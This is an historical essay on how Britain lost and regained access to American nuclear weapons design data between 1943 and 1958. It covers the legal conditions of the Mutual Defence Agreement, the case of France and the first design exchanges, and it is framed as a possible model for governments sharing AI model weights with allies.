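# Sharing nuclear weapons design information under the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, and its use as a model for sharing AI model weights

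## How Britain lost and regained access to American weapons data, 1943–1958

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement is a treaty under which the United States and the United Kingdom exchange classified information on nuclear weapons, including their design, along with nuclear materials and submarine reactor technology. The two governments signed it in Washington on 3 July 1958, and it came into force on 4 August. It is still in use, and Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a continuing exchange between the three American weapons laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. No other US ally has an arrangement of similar scope. In 1946, Congress had made it a crime, with a maximum penalty of death, to pass such information to any foreign country, including Britain.

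What happened in between bears on what a government needs before it shares its most dangerous technical knowledge with an ally, a question people now ask about artificial intelligence. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to shut all foreign nationals out of its two most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Washington lifted the controls within three weeks but kept the power to bring them back, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) found its best analogy in the ban of 1946, and noted that nuclear cooperation resumed only after Britain had shown that it could build a bomb alone. The bomb cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Britain tested its first one in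 1952 and then waited almost six more years for cooperation to resume.

*Restricted Data* is the American legal category for information on making and using nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material for energy. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it. Britain marks its equivalent ATOMIC. *Special nuclear material* means plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. Producing it takes large, expensive plants, and a country that has a bomb design still needs this material to build a bomb. *Model weights* are the numbers, typically billions of them, that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet doesn't receive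 the weights, which stay on the supplier's computers.

### The wartime partnership

Britain started the war ahead of the United States in atomic research. In July 1940 it offered the Americans access to its scientific research. The physicist John Cockcroft, who briefed them, found their atomic project smaller and less advanced than the British one, code-named Tube Alloys. The two countries traded information but kept their projects separate, ostensibly because the British doubted American security, although Soviet spies had already infiltrated the British project.

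By 1943 the Manhattan Project had far outgrown Britain's Tube Alloys project, and Churchill needed to secure British access to it. On 19 August he and President Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which merged the two projects. The reason given in the preamble was that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, and the greater expense had therefore fallen on the United States. The two leaders promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. Britain also agreed to let the American president decide its share of any post-war industrial or commercial benefits.

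The agreement limited who could share what information. Gordon Arneson quotes the relevant clauses in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a 1953 paper for the State Department. Members of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body that supervised the partnership, could exchange anything with one another and with their immediate technical advisers. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the research could share their results in full. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants, based on whether it would help to finish the bomb sooner. Britain would want this know-how about large plants after the war, but the agreement gave it no automatic right to any.

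In September 1944, Churchill tried to secure cooperation beyond the war. At Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two men initialled a short memorandum under which their countries would keep working together on military and commercial uses of atomic energy after Japan's defeat, unless both agreed to stop. It was a private understanding with no standing as a treaty. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. When a British representative raised the memorandum at a Combined Policy Committee meeting that June, the Americans could not find their copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for a photograph of the British one. Churchill sent it with a note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, explaining that an Air Ministry photographic section had taken the picture and a trusted officer had flown it out. The memorandum's typed date is 18 September, but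 a note in the margin corrects it to the 19th.

Finding the lost paper sooner would not have helped Britain much, because nothing in it bound Congress or the new president, Harry Truman.

### The McMahon Act and the spies

Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, assumed that the sharing would continue. The British thought of the bomb as a joint discovery. In Washington on 16 November, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum with Truman that called for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

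Within months, Britain and the United States were arguing over what "full and effective cooperation" covered. According to Arneson, the American members of the Combined Policy Committee asked whether the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register a new agreement, and whether publicity would spoil the talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. The Americans were reluctant to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. Attlee protested by telegram that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was now entitled to help with them. He added that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, and far less readily where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had taken the phrase to mean basic science. He said nobody had told him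 that it included designs for a plutonium plant, and that he had not signed on that understanding.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, became law on 1 August. It barred sharing Restricted Data with any foreign country, including America's wartime partners. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

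Early in 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the wartime laboratory in Montreal, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The arrest strengthened the case for a strict law, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Arneson doesn't mention Nunn May in his account of the quarrel, and the disputes over reactors and the United Nations were enough on their own to halt the talks that spring.

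Attlee's government pursued the bomb alone. It had approved a reactor and a plutonium plant in December 1945, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers formally decided to build a bomb. They feared that the United States might retreat into isolation, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would no longer count as a great power.

A shortage of uranium brought the Americans back to negotiations. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally. Britain had little use for its half yet, so stocks piled up there while the American programme ran short. By the end of 1947 about 1,900 tons lay in Lancashire for the joint purchasing agency, with another 1,350 for British use. The *Modus Vivendi* of 7 January 1948 gave the United States most of the available ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending what remained of Britain's say in the use of the American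 bomb. In exchange Britain received information, so far as American law permitted, in nine agreed areas, which included health and safety, radioisotopes, some kinds of reactor and the detection of distant explosions, but not weapons design.

Assessments of the Modus Vivendi differ. Arneson admitted in 1953 that the United States had been more restrictive in the exchange than Britain would like, and he blamed the McMahon Act. Michael Goodman, who has studied the intelligence side, calls the Modus Vivendi the greatest single event in the two countries' cooperation on atomic intelligence, because everything later in that field grew from it. These views can both be right, since estimates of what the Soviet Union was doing served both governments and revealed little about American bombs, and that channel stayed open even in the worst years.

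In 1949 the Americans proposed a larger bargain, in which they would set aside atomic bombs for British use if Britain curtailed its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons well before its own target date of late 1952, but only the components that war plans required would be kept in Britain, and the rest would stay in the United States and Canada. The British refused, arguing that a first-class power could not "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". They offered instead to limit their programme in return for American bombs. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, opposed this counter-offer. So did Senators Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, who sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the panel through which Congress oversaw the Commission.

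On 2 February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had been part of the British team at Los Alamos and had passed what he learned there to the Soviet Union. The proposal was then dropped. In mid-1951 the diplomat Donald Maclean, who had served on the Combined Policy Committee from January 1947 to August 1948, defected to Moscow.

The Fuchs and Maclean cases did more damage than Nunn May's. In 1946 the Americans were already disinclined to share, and Nunn May's spying gave them one more reason. In early 1950 the two governments were considering a bargain, and although Strauss and the senators might have blocked it anyway, Fuchs's arrest left its supporters with very little to say in its defence. Maclean's defection was worse in one respect, because he had taken part in the two governments' dealings on atomic matters, whereas Fuchs was a scientist who had slipped through vetting.

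### A British bomb, and a narrow opening

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. British leaders hoped the test would impress the Americans enough to restore the partnership, but it did not. The bomb was better than the American ones of 1946, but Britain was still several years behind. On 1 November the United States tested the first true hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful kind of weapon. The Joint Committee saw little that America would gain from an exchange.

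President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, sympathized with Britain. He had worked with the British throughout the war as the Allied commander in Europe. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. After the Soviet Union tested an advanced bomb in August 1953, he told Congress that the law was obsolete.

Although the president was sympathetic to sharing, the policy he approved in 1953 was modest. The National Security Council, his forum for defence and foreign policy, took up the question that December, and its executive secretary, James Lay, recorded the outcome in *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries*. The United States should tell selected allies more about the effects of nuclear weapons, how it would use them in a war in Europe, Soviet capabilities and civil defence. It should not give any foreign government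 detailed information on how to design and manufacture the weapons, or disclose the size of the American stockpile. The reason for caution was that officials had to assume the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union of anything they disclosed "would be very high". The policy allowed exceptions if a later decision found disclosure to be in the national interest.

The policy of sharing was mainly meant to get allies to act with the United States. Governments that understood the weapons could plan their own defence, would be more likely to support Washington in a crisis, and would keep helping it to buy uranium. Sharing also met a practical need. At a conference in Bermuda that same month, Eisenhower and Churchill, who was prime minister again, discussed lending American bombs to the Royal Air Force in wartime. The RAF could not use the bombs without knowing their weight, their dimensions and how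 they fell, and the McMahon Act forbade the Americans to share that information.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which became law on 30 August, partly relaxed the American ban on sharing nuclear weapons data. On 15 June 1955, Britain and the United States signed an agreement under the Act to share atomic information for mutual defence. The Americans could now describe a weapon's exterior and effects, and share what allies needed for planning and training. They still could not reveal how the inside worked, so the agreement fell far short of what the British wanted.

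The next attempt showed that a friendly president and a favourable legal opinion were not enough if the Joint Committee in Congress felt that the president was bypassing it. In January 1956 the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, ruled that the administration could lawfully negotiate to give Britain information on nuclear propulsion for submarines. On 13 June the two sides concluded an agreement that would have saved Britain millions of pounds in research. The Joint Committee objected because it doubted, despite Brownell's ruling, that the 1954 Act allowed the transfer, and because it doubted that Britain met the security standards in the 1955 agreement. With an election coming in November, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. He revived it in February 1957 with a directive that let Royal Navy officers study the American programme.

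### Why the door opened in 1957–58

Relations worsened in the autumn of 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal and the United States forced them to stop. Harold Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March to repair the damage. They discussed basing American missiles in Britain, and agreed in a secret annex to consult each other on nuclear testing and to follow a common policy on France's nuclear ambitions.

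On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch badly shocked Americans, who had taken their technical superiority for granted. The British ambassador, Harold Caccia, saw an opportunity, and at his suggestion Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October to urge that the two countries pool their resources. That same day a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Macmillan feared that opponents in Congress would use the accident against him, so he had spare copies of the official report and the printers' type destroyed.

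In Washington in late October, Eisenhower declared the two countries interdependent and promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. But he told Macmillan on the 24th that about four applications were so secret that hardly anyone in his own government knew of them, and that he would not share these until he was satisfied that the Soviets knew about them too. He thought the Soviets already knew about two. This principle makes some sense, since a leak does little harm when the adversary already has the secret.

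The leaders set up two working groups, one on missiles and one on nuclear cooperation. The second brought together Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority. Strauss had fought the 1949 bargain and was not fond of the British, but he got on with Plowden, and over the following months he came round to giving Britain the information. He also advised the administration that an open proposal to share hydrogen bomb secrets would probably fail in Congress's Joint Committee, so the amendments should be vague enough to give the president the authority without provoking a fight.

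On 8 November, two weeks after the Washington talks, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, Grapple X, at Christmas Island in the Pacific. Few dispute that success, but scholars disagree about two attempts earlier that year, in the summer, which gave disappointing yields. The physicist Norman Dombey and the historian Eric Grove have argued that Britain was bluffing about its thermonuclear ability at that stage. John Baylis, who has written at length on the negotiations, thinks the summer devices were genuine hydrogen bombs that underperformed.

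Historians differ on which of these things mattered most. Baylis gives much of the credit to Eisenhower and Macmillan, and to what he calls an advocacy coalition, an informal network of scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers in both countries who worked below ministerial level to restore the partnership. He admits that the evidence for the American half of that network is thin. Collaboration was illegal before 1958, so few Americans left traces of it, and he relies partly on what British officials told him in confidence. Timothy Botti's *The Long Wait* looks more closely at Congress and argues that the old complaint about British security lost its force once the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead and Britain had built a hydrogen bomb by itself. Jan Melissen is more sceptical about how harmonious the relationship was. He sets the talks in the wider politics of the Western alliance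 and describes British negotiators in the mid-1950s as having to accept one deception after another.

The order of events helps to sort these claims. Eisenhower had disliked the Act since at least 1953, so his dislike cannot explain why the change came in 1957. It does explain why he seized the chance when it came. He made his promise to Macmillan in October, before Grapple X, so the successful test cannot have prompted it, though he knew the British were close. Sputnik best explains the timing, but on its own it was a reason to help all of America's allies, and Eisenhower at first pressed for that, asking congressional leaders on 3 December for freedom to cooperate with the whole of NATO. The hydrogen bomb mattered most later, when Congress decided which allies the new law would cover. If Strauss had gone to the Joint Committee as an opponent, as he had in 1949, the bill might well have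 failed, as the submarine offer had.

The bill still met resistance, and the American side had not agreed on what to share. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, worried that special treatment for Britain would upset other allies. The British had a fairly precise aim. They wanted details of American weapons that would let British bombers and missiles carry them, which would save money and avoid the political trouble of further tests if an international moratorium began. On 27 January 1958 Strauss sent the draft amendments to Carl Durham, the chairman of the Joint Committee, whom Eisenhower had already won over. At hearings later that week, members asked pointed questions about the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The committee also disliked a proposed exchange of materials in which the United States would pay $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 to make. Senator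 Clinton Anderson opposed the scheme but found little support.

The House of Representatives passed the amendments on 19 June, with a new condition that limited weapons data to countries that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Only Britain then qualified. Congress gave the bill final approval on 30 June, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July. Dulles and Samuel Hood, the British minister in Washington, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement there the next day.

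## Which allies qualify to receive weapons design information

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), enacted on 2 July, allows the president to share nuclear weapons data with "another nation" that meets certain conditions. It does not mention Britain, and in principle any ally could meet the conditions. General wording was easier to defend abroad, which mattered to Dulles because he worried about offending other allies. He had wanted for years to tell them more, and in June 1954 he asked Congress to relax the ban of 1946 for allies in general, calling it "a real handicap" to collective defence, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Secrets Exchange*. The 1958 law gave him less than he had hoped for. While the bill was still in Congress, he told Macmillan that the Joint Committee's version was satisfactory, though "not quite what we had wanted", in a talk summarized in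 the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

### The conditions in the law

Three sections of the amended Atomic Energy Act govern this kind of sharing. Section 144 covers information, section 91c covers equipment and nuclear material, and section 123 covers the agreement that the two governments must have before they share any of these.

The Atomic Energy Commission or the Department of Defense first sends the president a draft agreement and a recommendation. The draft must set out the terms, scope and duration of the cooperation. It must also include the ally's guarantee that it will keep to agreed security standards and will not pass material or Restricted Data to unauthorized people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allows.

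The president must then determine that the cooperation will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it. The Act allows some risk and does not specify how to measure it, so the president has wide discretion to weigh the danger of a leak against the military benefit. For parts, reactors and materials, section 91c requires the same finding for each proposed transfer as well as for the cooperation as a whole.

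For as long as the sharing lasts, the ally must also take part with the United States in an international defence arrangement, in practice usually NATO, and make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence.

Congress reviews a proposed agreement last. Under the 1958 amendments, an agreement had to be before Congress for 60 days while Congress was in session. It could then take effect unless both houses had passed a concurrent resolution against it, which a president cannot veto. The amendments shortened the wait to 30 days for the rest of 1958, so the US–UK agreement, which reached Congress on 3 July, could come into force on 4 August.

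All of this applies to every kind of military sharing. Some kinds carry a further condition:

| What an ally may receive | Further condition | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Information for planning, training, assessing enemies and fitting weapons to aircraft or missiles | The ally needs the information for one of those purposes | 144b |
| Non-nuclear parts of a weapons system, but not of the weapon itself | The parts will not add significantly to the ally's ability to design or make weapons | 91c(1) |
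| Military reactors, their fuel and data on their design | None | 91c(2), 91c(3), 144c(2) |
| Non-nuclear parts of a weapon | Substantial progress | 91c(1) |
| Nuclear material for weapons | Substantial progress, and the ally needs the material to improve its weapons capability | 91c(4) |
| Data for improving the ally's own weapons | Substantial progress, and the ally needs the data for that purpose | 144c(1) |

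A country can receive reactors without having made progress towards a nuclear weapon, so the United States can supply submarine reactors to Australia, which has no nuclear weapons. *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) sets out the sections of the Atomic Energy Act that allow this.

The Mutual Defence Agreement repeats the main conditions, often word for word. The preamble to the text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), states that both countries have made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons and are contributing materially to their mutual defence. Article I makes cooperation depend on those contributions continuing, and on a finding that it "will promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to defence and security. The Agreement differs from the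 Act in two ways. First, the government sending something makes the finding, so Britain has to judge the risk of sharing its secrets with the United States, just as the president judges the risk of sharing American secrets with Britain. Second, substantial progress appears only in the preamble, as a fact that the two governments accepted when they signed, so Britain does not have to prove it again. Its contribution to defence and the level of risk remain open to review.

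### The substantial progress test

An ally passes the test if it "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The Act does not define those words, but according to the Joint Committee's report on the bill, the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with laboratories, factories, a test site and trained people to run them. Theoretical knowledge of weapons design would not be enough, nor would testing a small number of weapons.

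Britain was well past that point in 1958. It had successfully tested nuclear weapons, and the V-bombers it had built to carry them were coming into service with a few atomic bombs by 1956, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. No other American ally had yet tested a nuclear weapon.

Congress wanted the test because the administration's draft could have allowed a president to help almost any ally towards a bomb. In June 1958 the Federation of American Scientists, a campaigning group that included many nuclear physicists, warned that each new nuclear power would make the stalemate with the Soviet Union more precarious, though it accepted sharing with Britain as a special case. Senator Clinton Anderson put the Federation's statement in the Congressional Record on the day he offered amendments to the bill. *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), a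 Federation newsletter named after an unrelated court case, describes the episode. Anderson's amendments extended the test to the non-nuclear parts of weapons, so that no ally could collect what he called a "do-it-yourself atomic bomb kit".

The Senate accepted them. Its debate made clear that only Britain would qualify for the time being, but there was an objection that a later government might apply the phrase loosely unless the law defined it more clearly. The objection was sound, because a committee's report guides how a law is read but is not part of the law. The main protection against a loose reading was the 60 days in which Congress could block an agreement.

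The case for sharing rested largely on avoiding waste. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958) repeated his complaint that it was "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to use talent and money on problems their friends had already solved. By itself, this argument would most strongly favor helping an ally at the very beginning of its research, which has the most effort to save, but that would create a new nuclear power. The test limits sharing to states that already have the bomb, so they get better weapons for less money and the number of nuclear powers stays the same.

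One objection is that the test rewards states for building a bomb first. An ally can qualify for design information only if it goes ahead with its own weapons programme, which Washington would generally prefer it not to do. It must also pay for years of the duplicated research that Eisenhower deplored before anyone may help it avoid more. The objection has some force, because Britain itself might well have failed the test in 1958 if Attlee's government had accepted the American bargain of 1949 and curtailed its programme.

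Supporters of the test could reply that a bomb programme is very expensive, and that a president may still refuse to help an ally that becomes eligible by building one. Whether that reply works depends on how the United States treated France, the next ally to build a bomb.

### What allies without the bomb receive

American lawmakers had a practical reason to share some secret information with the other allies. NATO plans called for allied aircraft and artillery to use American nuclear weapons in a European war, and their crews could not prepare for that without it.

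Section 144b creates a lower tier of sharing. An ally may receive Restricted Data it needs to make defence plans, to train its forces to use nuclear weapons and defend against them, to assess what an enemy could do, or to develop aircraft and missiles compatible with the weapons they carry. Section 91c also lets an ally receive certain non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, meaning equipment outside the weapon that contains or reveals secret atomic information.

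Belgium's agreement of May 1962 was typical, and the United States already had similar ones with West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Turkey, Italy and France. Gerald Johnson of the Department of Defense described at a closed hearing how an ally acquired a nuclear role. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later published the hearing, with the secret passages removed, as *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962). NATO's planners first received general atomic information, under an agreement in force since March 1956. They then set goals for each country's forces. Finally, the country equipped and trained particular units, which required its own agreement with the United States. Belgium already flew F-84 strike aircraft. Its pilots could do their basic training without American secrets, but needed them to complete their training in nuclear operations. If Belgium later gave that role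 to the F-104G, the United States might have to share more.

U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department assured the committee that Belgium would receive no information for designing, developing or making atomic weapons. The two tiers differ chiefly in the purpose of the information shared. Section 144b lets the United States share some facts about a weapon's design, such as those an engineer needs to fit a bomb to an aircraft, but not data meant to improve the ally's ability to build its own bombs.

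In July 1959 the physicist William Davidon testified for the Federation of American Scientists against lower-tier agreements to exchange information on the use of nuclear weapons with seven allies (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Opposes Atom Data Exchange*, 1959). A year earlier, the federation had accepted that Britain should receive far more sensitive material.

NATO members also receive atomic information through the alliance itself, under the current ATOMAL Agreement, which dates from March 1965. It covers only information, not the parts of weapons systems that agreements with individual countries allow. The United States must complete its full approval procedure for each new member before that member can receive anything. When Croatia joined the arrangement, President Obama had to find that sharing with it would promote defence without unreasonable risk, and then send the agreement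 to Congress for 60 days (White House, *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation*, 2013). Croatia has never had a nuclear weapons programme, which this tier does not require.

### France, the ally with a bomb and no treaty

France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960. The United States made an agreement with France the following year, but it was the same kind as Belgium's.

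The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission recommended the agreement with France to President Kennedy on 20 July 1961, and he made the required finding the next day. In September he asked Congress to waive the 60-day waiting period because of the crisis over West Berlin. The testimony and the text of the agreement are in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961). U. Alexis Johnson told the committee that French firmness over Berlin, and President de Gaulle's support for Eisenhower at a failed summit the year before, had contributed to the finding that France was making substantial contributions to mutual defence. Johnson was citing diplomatic support as evidence for a condition that sounds military, which suggests that a president who wants to find an ally's contribution sufficient can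 do so without much trouble.

Senator John Pastore asked whether the United States had stopped discouraging its NATO allies from building their own nuclear weapons. Johnson answered that the policy was unchanged.

Under their treaties with the United States, France received much less than Britain. Article II of the French agreement lists the four purposes of the lower tier in almost the same words as the British one, but it lacks the British article's further paragraph on information that improves the recipient's ability to design, develop and make atomic weapons. Both agreements rule out the transfer of complete weapons. The French one also rules out the transfer of special nuclear material and the weapons' non-nuclear parts.

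In 1961 France had tested only a handful of devices, so by the Joint Committee's standard it had arguably not yet made substantial progress. That reason no longer applied by August 1968, when France tested a hydrogen bomb, but by then its relations with the United States were poor. De Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and the two countries had suspended the 1961 agreement.

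Under President Nixon, the United States secretly began to help the French nuclear force anyway. The Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed this in 1989 in "The Covert French Connection", a *Foreign Policy* article that drew on interviews with former officials. He described help with ballistic missiles, weapons technology and safety, and a practice called *negative guidance*, in which French scientists explained what they were trying and Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011) compares the method to a game of twenty questions. Ullman dated the start of the help to 1973, but declassified papers that William Burr of the National Security Archive published in 2011 put it in 1970–71. The papers also confirm negative guidance from the American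 side, as WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* points out, and the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned it in his memoirs in 1991.

Ullman thought the programme "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", because the 1958 amendments had in effect limited this kind of help to Britain. The White House replied that all the cooperation fell under the 1961 agreement, which the two governments had revived in 1972 and widened in 1985 to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations. It insisted that the exchanges were confidential but not covert. A Pentagon spokesman added that the Americans had helped make French missiles more effective and better able to survive an attack.

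The 1961 resolution before Congress would only have waived the 60-day wait for one lower-tier agreement with France, leaving the substantial progress test unchanged. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, which reported the dispute, mistakenly said that Kennedy had asked Congress that year to amend the Act for France's benefit, and sided partly with the White House on that ground.

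Ullman weakened his charge by conceding that most of the exchanges avoided weapons design and that much of the technology was not classified. Help with missiles and their command systems is fairly easy to defend under the lower tier, but Ullman appears to have been right about the negative guidance on warheads. An American weapons scientist who tells a French one that an approach will fail has passed on information about how to design a weapon, even if no document changes hands, and the 1961 agreement did not authorize such help.

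Nixon could have shared design information with France lawfully by sending Congress an agreement like Britain's. By 1970 France could probably have passed the substantial progress test, but Nixon would have had to argue in public that a country outside NATO's military command was contributing materially to mutual defence, and that it now deserved American help with a bomb the United States had spent a decade discouraging.

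France's experience therefore only partly supports the objection to the test. Building a bomb did change how the United States treated France. Kennedy later offered it advanced missiles and submarines, and Nixon gave it secret advice. But France did not get a treaty like Britain's, so an ally that built a bomb in the hope of getting such a treaty would have risked a great deal of money.

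## What counts as design information, and what was exchanged

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement has one paragraph that the French agreement of 1961 lacked, on information meant to help the recipient build better nuclear weapons. This material can be called *design information*, although the agreement does not use the term or list the facts it covers. As in the American law, whether a fact counts depends on the purpose of sharing it. The weight of an American bomb, for example, is design information when a British laboratory wants to learn how light a bomb can be.

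### The two routes in Article II

Article II governs the exchange of information. Paragraph A covers information that the two governments jointly determine is necessary for one of five purposes. Four of them, including defence planning and training, make up the lower tier that Belgium and France also received. The fifth is work on military reactors.

Paragraph B covers other classified information about nuclear weapons. The government that holds the information, the *originating party*, must consult the government that would receive it, the *recipient party*. The originating party then decides alone whether sharing is "necessary to improve the recipient's atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability", in the words of the 1958 text printed in the United Nations Treaty Series. The rule applies to both governments, so Britain decides which of its own designs to give the United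 States.

The United States can refuse to share information under either paragraph, because a joint determination under paragraph A needs American consent. Paragraph A therefore gives Britain less additional power than it appears to. It does give Britain standing to argue, because the treaty expects the two governments to decide together about planning information. Under paragraph B, Britain has no standing to contest an American conclusion that it does not need a certain design.

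Under Paragraph B, each party "will exchange" design information only if the originating party has found the exchange necessary, so a government can withhold a design without breaking the treaty. Because "necessary" is a flexible word, an American official could refuse by arguing that Britain would manage without the design, or share by arguing that almost any good design would improve British work. The originating party must also judge the risk acceptable under Article I, and American law requires the president to make his own determination. Under Article IV, the originating party does not guarantee that what it sends is accurate or complete, so Britain would have no claim under the treaty if a drawing turned out to be wrong.

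Britain felt the effects of this discretion in the 1960s. An air commodore on the staff of the Chief of the Defence Staff described them in 1987, after the Defence Secretary asked how firmly the United States was bound to keep helping (Nonproarchive, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, 2024). He explained that the exchange depended heavily on how the Americans assessed British capability. When Britain stopped nuclear testing, from 1963 to 1971 by his dates, the United States limited its support to basic technology. It restored and extended the exchange of designs after British tests resumed. Britain then showed that it could finish the warhead for Chevaline, an upgrade to its Polaris missiles, on its own, and it demonstrated advanced designs in underground tests. He credited these successes with gaining Britain access to the nuclear aspects of the US Trident system.

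This is a British officer's reading of American motives, and the US government may have had other reasons for cutting back. But it fits the wording of paragraph B, because a country that has let its weapons work lapse has less capability for new information to improve. Britain never had to pass the substantial progress test again after 1958, but American officials seem to have kept applying something like it in practice.

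### The first exchanges

On 19 August 1958, about two weeks after the Agreement came into force, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote jointly to Eisenhower to recommend a first exchange on weapons research, design and manufacture. They set out what they proposed to tell the British and asked him to make the finding on risk that the Act required. The State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* describes these steps. The Agreement allowed the Americans to share design information in general, but the president still had to approve this particular exchange.

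The two sides met in Washington on 27 and 28 August. (The acting chairman's letter also lists the 29th, and a quarterly report by his commission gives 25–27 August.) The American delegation included Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The British sent William Penney and William Cook from Aldermaston, their weapons laboratory, and Frederick Brundrett, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser. Penney had doubted that the Americans would be of much help.

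The Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven of theirs. According to the quarterly report, which the advocacy group ICAAD has put online, the Americans handed over a written report on weapons that were in production or soon would be, then gave more detail orally. The British designs included Green Grass, a warhead already in service, and several devices for a series of tests then under way at Christmas Island. One of these devices, Halliard 1, interested the Americans so much that Cook changed the test programme to fire it in place of a lighter version.

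Macmillan was delighted, and wrote in his diary that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all give". The Atomic Energy Commission largely supported his view that Britain also had something to offer. It told the Joint Committee in Congress that British research on both atomic and hydrogen bombs was advanced, and that some of it would benefit the United States.

The second meeting was held at the Sandia laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 17 to 19 September, or two days earlier by the commission's dates, and the exchange was much more detailed than at the first. According to the same report in ICAAD's collection, the Americans supplied blueprints, material specifications, and theoretical and experimental results for several warheads, including some still in development, and the British supplied similar information about their own. Eric Younson, a member of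 the British team, remembered that the Americans called a recess after Cook described two British devices, apparently because they had not expected the British to know so much.

British and American designers had worked in isolation from each other for twelve years, and each side had solved problems that still troubled the other. John Corner, one of the British scientists at Albuquerque, estimated that the British had gained two years' worth of knowledge. This is one participant's judgement, and nobody can check it because we do not know how fast Britain would have progressed alone. The estimate is plausible for a programme that had taken more than ten years to get that far, but it covers only what the British learned, and turning that knowledge into weapons took longer.

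Accounts of these months seem to conflict on whether the United States would share information on hydrogen bombs. According to Timothy Botti's history of the negotiations, it agreed to share information only on weapons similar to those Britain already had, which would rule out hydrogen bombs for the immediate future. Yet several of the nine designs the Americans described in August, including the Mark 28, were hydrogen bombs.

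The two accounts probably describe different moments. Botti's covers July, when the Agreement was before Congress, and concerns how the administration meant to use its new powers. Article II does not exclude hydrogen bombs, so the limit was American policy, which the executive could lift without amending the treaty. The letter of 19 August, which proposed a scope for the first exchange, gave Eisenhower an opportunity to do so. Hydrogen bombs could also have met the similarity standard without a change of policy, because the standard depended on what Britain had. Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957 and fired another device in its new series on 22 August, five days before the Washington meeting.

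It is hard to be certain what was exchanged because, as the National Security Archive points out, governments have declassified far less about the exchange of nuclear information than about missiles. In February 1959 the opposition MP George Brown asked about an American proposal to give Britain everything it needed to make a light and very powerful hydrogen warhead for a rocket. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, replied that the two governments had exchanged "extensive information on nuclear weapon design" under Article II, but refused to give details, according to Hansard (1959), the official record of Parliament.

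### Red Snow, an American design made in Britain

Britain soon used one of the American designs, the W28 warhead of the Mark 28. At the time of the meetings, the RAF's new bomb, Yellow Sun, carried the Green Grass warhead, which was heavy and used a lot of expensive nuclear material. The W28 was lighter and far more economical, so Britain decided to manufacture its own version, code-named Red Snow, for a second model of Yellow Sun and for the Blue Steel missile.

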